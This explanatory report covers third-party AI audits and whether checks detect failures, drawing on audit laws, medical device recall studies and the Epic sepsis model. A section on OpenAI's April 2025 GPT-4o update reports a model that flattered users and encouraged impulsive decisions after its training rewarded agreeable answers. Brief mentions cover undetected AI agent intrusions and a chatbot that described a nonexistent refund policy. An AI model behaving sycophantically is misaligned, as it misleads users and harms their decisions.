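| Law | Passed or enacted in 2026 | Who must have an audit | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | September | Nobody | The state can designate organisations as independent verifiers |
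| California AB 1405 | September | Nobody | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May | Nobody | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers; companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases |
| Virginia HB 797 | April | Nobody | A study of whether independent verifiers would be useful |

Only Illinois requires audits, and its requirement has not yet taken effect. The developer must "retain a third party" to check its compliance with the law's duties, which include publishing a safety framework. The developer therefore hires its own auditor, though the auditor must otherwise be financially independent.

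Two federal proposals would go further and require a licensed organisation to assess frontier developers every six months. The US House of Representatives' discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would protect assessors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This could help them report bad news, but it would also protect careless assessors. Members of Congress introduced the other proposal, the FRONTIER AI Act, in July.

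In the European Union, the Commission gained power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

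When the Commission appoints the experts, the company neither chooses nor pays them, as in Gujarat. But the Act only allows the Commission to evaluate models and doesn't require it to do so regularly. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators for the most capable models, with exceptions such as when a company searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one.

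### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The test is a simple calculation. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is

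0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for these groups broken down by sex. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The remaining employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

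For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners to study audits from the auditors' side. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and the companies that build the tools. Interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, a question the White House accord also leaves open.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them. The city's helpline misrouted 75% of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

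New York's experience suggests that a mandate needs a public list of who is covered and an authority that looks for violations without waiting for complaints. Illinois's task will be easier in one respect because its law covers only a few large developers, but someone will still have to read their audits and decide what happens after an adverse finding.

### What companies do after an adverse finding

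In November 2026, researchers at Harvard published the first large count of public responses to outside evaluations. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers narrowed the findings down as follows:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
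| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific, proportionate company response on public record | 154 (86%) |

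A response had to be a specific step by the company, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not qualify, nor would a repair it made without crediting the evaluator.

The 86% may therefore overstate the share of findings that companies ignored. A company might fix a fault quietly to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit, or because describing the repair would help attackers. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The public record shows responses to only 25, or 14%, and can't show how many other findings companies acted on.

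A public response also doesn't prove that the fault is gone, as OpenAI's unverified fixes to its monitoring illustrate.

The researchers also found little evidence that governments acted on the findings. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had documented effects on policy, and only one of those involved binding action. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs.

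Other proposals describe how such procedures might work. Charnock and colleagues would make a named senior employee responsible for the response, and have the company publish which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, if the board didn't resolve them, to a government body. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator retest each repair, check that it hadn't caused new faults, and keep unresolved disputes in the record. A company could still reject a finding, but it would have to give its reasons.

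### Accreditation and a body that audits auditors

Someone also has to decide who is qualified to audit, and then check the auditors' work. Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that would approve organisations for specific kinds of evaluation. Approval to assess AI classroom tutors, for example, would not cover cyberattack tests. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, then choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess.

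The oversight body would re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and those that attracted credible complaints. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the work at its own expense, and it could lose its approval after repeated failures. Evaluators would also take proficiency tests, some hidden among their ordinary cases so that they couldn't give them special effort.

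Part of the model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. There is some evidence that its inspections matter. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments blocked inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had serious weaknesses in its financial controls. However, accounting has detailed standards for judging audits. The proposed AI fund would also go further than the accounting system, in which listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

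The UK government has chosen a more gradual approach. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms. It favoured starting with individuals because the standards for judging firms and methods were still immature. It planned to bring together organisations to write a code of ethics and a list of required skills, as steps towards professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

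Certification would show that an auditor has relevant knowledge, but not that a particular report is accurate or that a client put no pressure on its author. A second team could test the report more directly by repeating a random sample of the original tests on the same version of the model and publishing any differences. This doesn't have to wait for a full set of standards.

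## Do these checks detect failures?

To judge a check, we need to know how many faults were present in the systems it examined, how many it caught, and how often it raised a false alarm about a sound system. The detection rate is the number of faults caught divided by the number present, but public records seldom contain either figure. Developers usually fix the faults they find before release without telling anyone, and no one can count the faults that remain unnoticed. Outsiders mostly hear about faults that every check missed and that later caused visible trouble.

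Such records are equally consistent with very good checks and very bad ones. By the end of August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI medical devices on the FDA's public list. Suppose each recall involved one fault that the checks before sale had missed. The public would see the same 43 recalls whether those checks had caught 387 other faults, a detection rate of 90% (387/430), or only five, a rate of about 10% (5/48).

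Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting faults, as in the blind audits of language models, but the rate then applies only to the kinds of fault they planted. Another method is to have two teams search the same system separately. Suppose the first team finds 30 faults, the second finds 20, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's faults, which suggests that it found about half of all the faults, so there are about 60. The teams have found 40 between them, so about 20 remain.

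This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both tend to notice the same obvious faults, they might have 18 in common instead of 10. The estimated total would then be 30 × 20 / 18, or about 33. The teams would already have found 32, so only about one fault would seem to remain, even if the system still contained many obscure ones.

### Why extra checks add less than they seem to

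Shared weaknesses also limit what a team gains by adding checks. Suppose a developer runs three checks, each of which finds 60% of faults. If they miss faults independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.4³ = 0.064, or 6.4%.

If all three miss the same faults, 40% get through, and the second and third checks have added nothing.

Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Say that 30% of faults are invisible to all three checks, and that each check independently finds six-sevenths of the other 70%, which is 60% of the total. The share missed is then

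0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ = 0.302.

A fourth check of the same kind would lower this only from 30.2% to 30.0%. A different kind of check that found only one fault in five, but was equally likely to find those the existing checks cannot detect, would lower it to about 24%. A weak check can therefore be worth more than another strong one if it can find faults that the existing checks cannot.

Extra checks also bring extra false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5% of sound systems, together they will flag 14%.

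*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug that three checks on training missed. The bug was in TRL, a popular library for training language models, and it made some training runs use the wrong quantity in part of their calculations. The measured error fell as usual, the reward rose and benchmark scores looked plausible. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the published formula. That comparison didn't depend on how the trained model behaved, but it came too late for anyone who had already trained a model with the faulty code.

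### Recalls of AI medical devices

If checks before sale catch faults, devices that undergo more checks should need fewer recalls. Researchers can test this on medical devices because the FDA publishes a summary of each device's evidence and a record of recalls. A recall can mean correcting a product or removing it from the market. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. Makers using this route must show that their device is equivalent to an existing one, but they don't have to test it on patients. Some run a clinical study anyway.

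For *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues read the summaries for all 903 devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 13 had a reported clinical performance study.

| Devices | Number | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Summary says there was no such study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
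| Summary doesn't say | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Makers recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. But they recalled devices containing hardware almost six times as often as pure software, and hardware can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Hardware alone could account for the gap between devices with and without a study if 57% of the devices without a study contained hardware and only 5% of those with one did. That would be a very uneven split, but a milder one could explain part of the gap.

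The 505 studies also vary in design. Only 53 were identified as prospective or randomised, and for 259 the summary didn't give the design.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the recall database about three months later. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, but not for hardware, they calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

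A June 2026 follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used the same 903 devices and 43 recalls as Windecker and colleagues, added safety reports from the United States and 18 European countries, and modelled the time until recall. Devices whose summaries didn't say whether there had been a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, but Ren and colleagues count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. The ratio for hardware was 4.45, with an interval well above 1.

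For a typical imaging device with hardware and no reported safety problems, their model puts the risk of recall within a year at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. Both estimates are very uncertain, with intervals of roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%.

All three papers find an association in the same direction, but they aren't independent confirmations, because two use identical devices and recalls and the third draws on the same FDA list. Their estimates of the association's size also differ. The estimate falls from about threefold to 1.39 once the model includes hardware and other features.

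The lower figure could be too low. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor validation leads to such problems, which then lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. Their statistical method is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero.

None of these figures shows that clinical studies prevent recalls. A careful company may both run a study and write better software, so its devices could have fewer recalls even if the study caught nothing. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault and a company to act on it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. The companies may also sell to more hospitals, which would make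 faults in their devices more likely to be noticed.

It is unclear which recalls a clinical study could have prevented. Lee and colleagues classed 109 of the 182 as diagnostic or measurement errors, which a good study might well reveal. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the stated causes of 162 recalls. The largest category, at 42%, was software design, which could mean a bad model or a bug in the screen that displays its results. Another 23% were still under investigation. Most of the stated causes come from the manufacturers, who may not want to describe their own testing as inadequate.

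### The Epic sepsis model

Individual failures show more clearly where a check went wrong. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

The problems with Epic's sepsis prediction model began with its data. Epic used records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. There were about 405,000 patient encounters, so the dataset was large enough. But according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It also dated the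 start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

The model's inputs included antibiotic prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion. This is a form of leakage, because a warning is useful only if it arrives before the doctor has recognized the infection.

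Epic validated its sepsis model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But testing a model against a faulty definition of sepsis can't show that the definition is faulty. Hospitals could have caught the problem next, but they commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

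An outside study at the University of Michigan, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), exposed the fault. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The AUC fell to 0.63.

At the alert setting examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. In 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44 and raise 159 false alarms.

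Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do that, but the model would then miss more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and when it begins. That is generous to Epic, since a hospital buys the model to find patients whom its doctors haven't yet recognised.

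Later studies made it unlikely that the Michigan result was a fluke. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of the studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and in those where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

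Epic released a second version in 2022, with a new type of model that each hospital can train further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

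This is good evidence that the repair worked, with some reservations. Staff could see the new version's alerts during the study, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders, so some alerts could have counted as correct only because they prompted them. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They didn't measure whether patients did better.

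False alarms also remain common. When set to catch 60% of cases, the new version was right about only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

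The checks on GPT-4o failed much faster and in a different way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model, which ran ChatGPT for most users at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and described its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

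| Check | What it showed | Why it didn't prevent the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Generally good results | No test used for release decisions measured sycophancy |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | They didn't identify sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like it | People can like being flattered |
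| Monitoring after release | By 27 April, the behaviour was clearly not what OpenAI wanted | The update had already reached the public |

The fault came from training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Testing each change separately would not necessarily have revealed the problem.

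The user trial had much the same weakness as the training, because thumbs-up ratings and a trial that asks whether users like the model can both reward agreeable answers. The expert testers were more independent, and only they noticed anything wrong before release. OpenAI had to decide whether their vague impression justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

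This was only partly a failure of detection, because one check raised a concern and the people in charge overruled it. A high detection rate is of little use if nobody acts on the findings, and the Belfer Center's count of outside evaluations that received no public response suggests that this problem isn't confined to one update.

OpenAI responded quickly once the update was public. It changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the older version on 28 April, which took about a day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores look good. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake, although its admission that it had overruled its own testers is unflattering.

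### Which failures set off an alarm

Collections of incidents give a broader picture of what happens after release, though they disagree about how often alarms work.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 at a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Automatic alarms detected 115 of them (74%) before customers reported a problem.

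In most of the 156 failures, the system gave no answer. About 60% arose in the software that runs the models, usually from timeouts, exhausted resources or crashes. Only about five involved invalid output caused by a configuration error. It is easy to detect that a server has stopped responding, but much harder to detect that it has promptly returned a wrong answer.

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, in systems that combine several components, such as a search tool and a language model. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing its health checks. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

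At one company, a scheduled job changed how the system indexed its documents but not how it encoded users' questions. The search tool kept returning documents, many of them irrelevant, and the language model kept writing fluent answers from them. Nobody noticed until a user complained nine days later. Each component was working, so separate checks found nothing wrong.

Bajaj collected 50 incidents, of which 36 are real public cases and 14 are synthetic composites of anonymised company failures. The main count excludes the composites. No alarm went off in 19 of the 36 public cases (53%), and people discovered these failures through audits, manual reviews or complaints. In one, an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that didn't exist.

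The share of silent failures, 19 of 36 cases, is uncertain. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true share could be between about 37% and 68%. Only Bajaj labelled all the cases. A second engineer labelled 20 of them and agreed every time, but the comparison covered only the type of failure, not whether an alarm had gone off. Five of the 19 silent cases belong to a category that Bajaj defines as failures of the measuring system, so they were bound to be silent. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon software, which was an accounting system, not AI.

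All three samples leave out failures that nobody noticed, so they probably understate how often alarms stay silent. Bajaj's also has the opposite bias, because a fault that sets off an alarm and is gone in ten minutes seldom reaches a court or a newspaper. The exact percentages therefore don't mean much, but the difference between kinds of failure is more convincing because it appears in both samples that compare them, Paul and Nandy's and Bajaj's. In Bajaj's sample, none of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but 8 of the 13 safety and compliance failures were. The difference also has an obvious explanation, since ordinary alarms measure whether a system responds, how fast, and with how many error messages. Some of the AI agent intrusions of 2026 went unnoticed for weeks even though the agents' actions were recorded.

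Teams can add checks on the content of answers. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components, injected 23 types of fault and ran each scenario 100 times. Checks placed between the components, such as a minimum relevance score for retrieved documents, caught 73% of the silent failures. They typically added about an eighth of a second to each request.

That is a real detection rate, because the researchers knew how many faults they had injected. But they took the faults from their own list of known problems, which they also used to design the checks, so the rate for unexpected faults is probably lower. Their main results also don't include a false-alarm rate, so a company can't tell from them how many good answers the checks would delay.

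### Faults that checks caught in time

Some checks find problems before they reach users. Nubank, for example, tested its AI agents on simulated customers and found faults before the agents spoke to real ones. Public examples are hard to find, and the best documented ones again concern sepsis.

Epic's internal validation of its second model showed that scores were erratic during a patient's first hour in hospital if there was no blood count yet, so Epic advised hospitals to disregard those scores. This avoided misleading alerts, but 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied began in that window, so those patients had no reliable score in time.

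Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it silently from March to August 2024 and described the trial in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The model scored patients every 15 minutes across 198,494 encounters, but no clinician saw the results, so alerts couldn't influence treatment or the diagnosis of sepsis.

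The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the researchers' three definitions of sepsis, and was 0.89 under the definition used to train it. At a setting that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 19% of patients without sepsis. Staff would have had to assess nearly nine flagged patients to find one real case. The model was also less accurate in intensive care than in the emergency department.

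Dutta and colleagues then checked for the fault that had made the first version fail. Under that definition, the AUC didn't fall when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore still depend on what doctors already suspect. The hospitals learned this in less than six months, before any alert reached a doctor, whereas the first version had been on sale for about three years when the Michigan study appeared.
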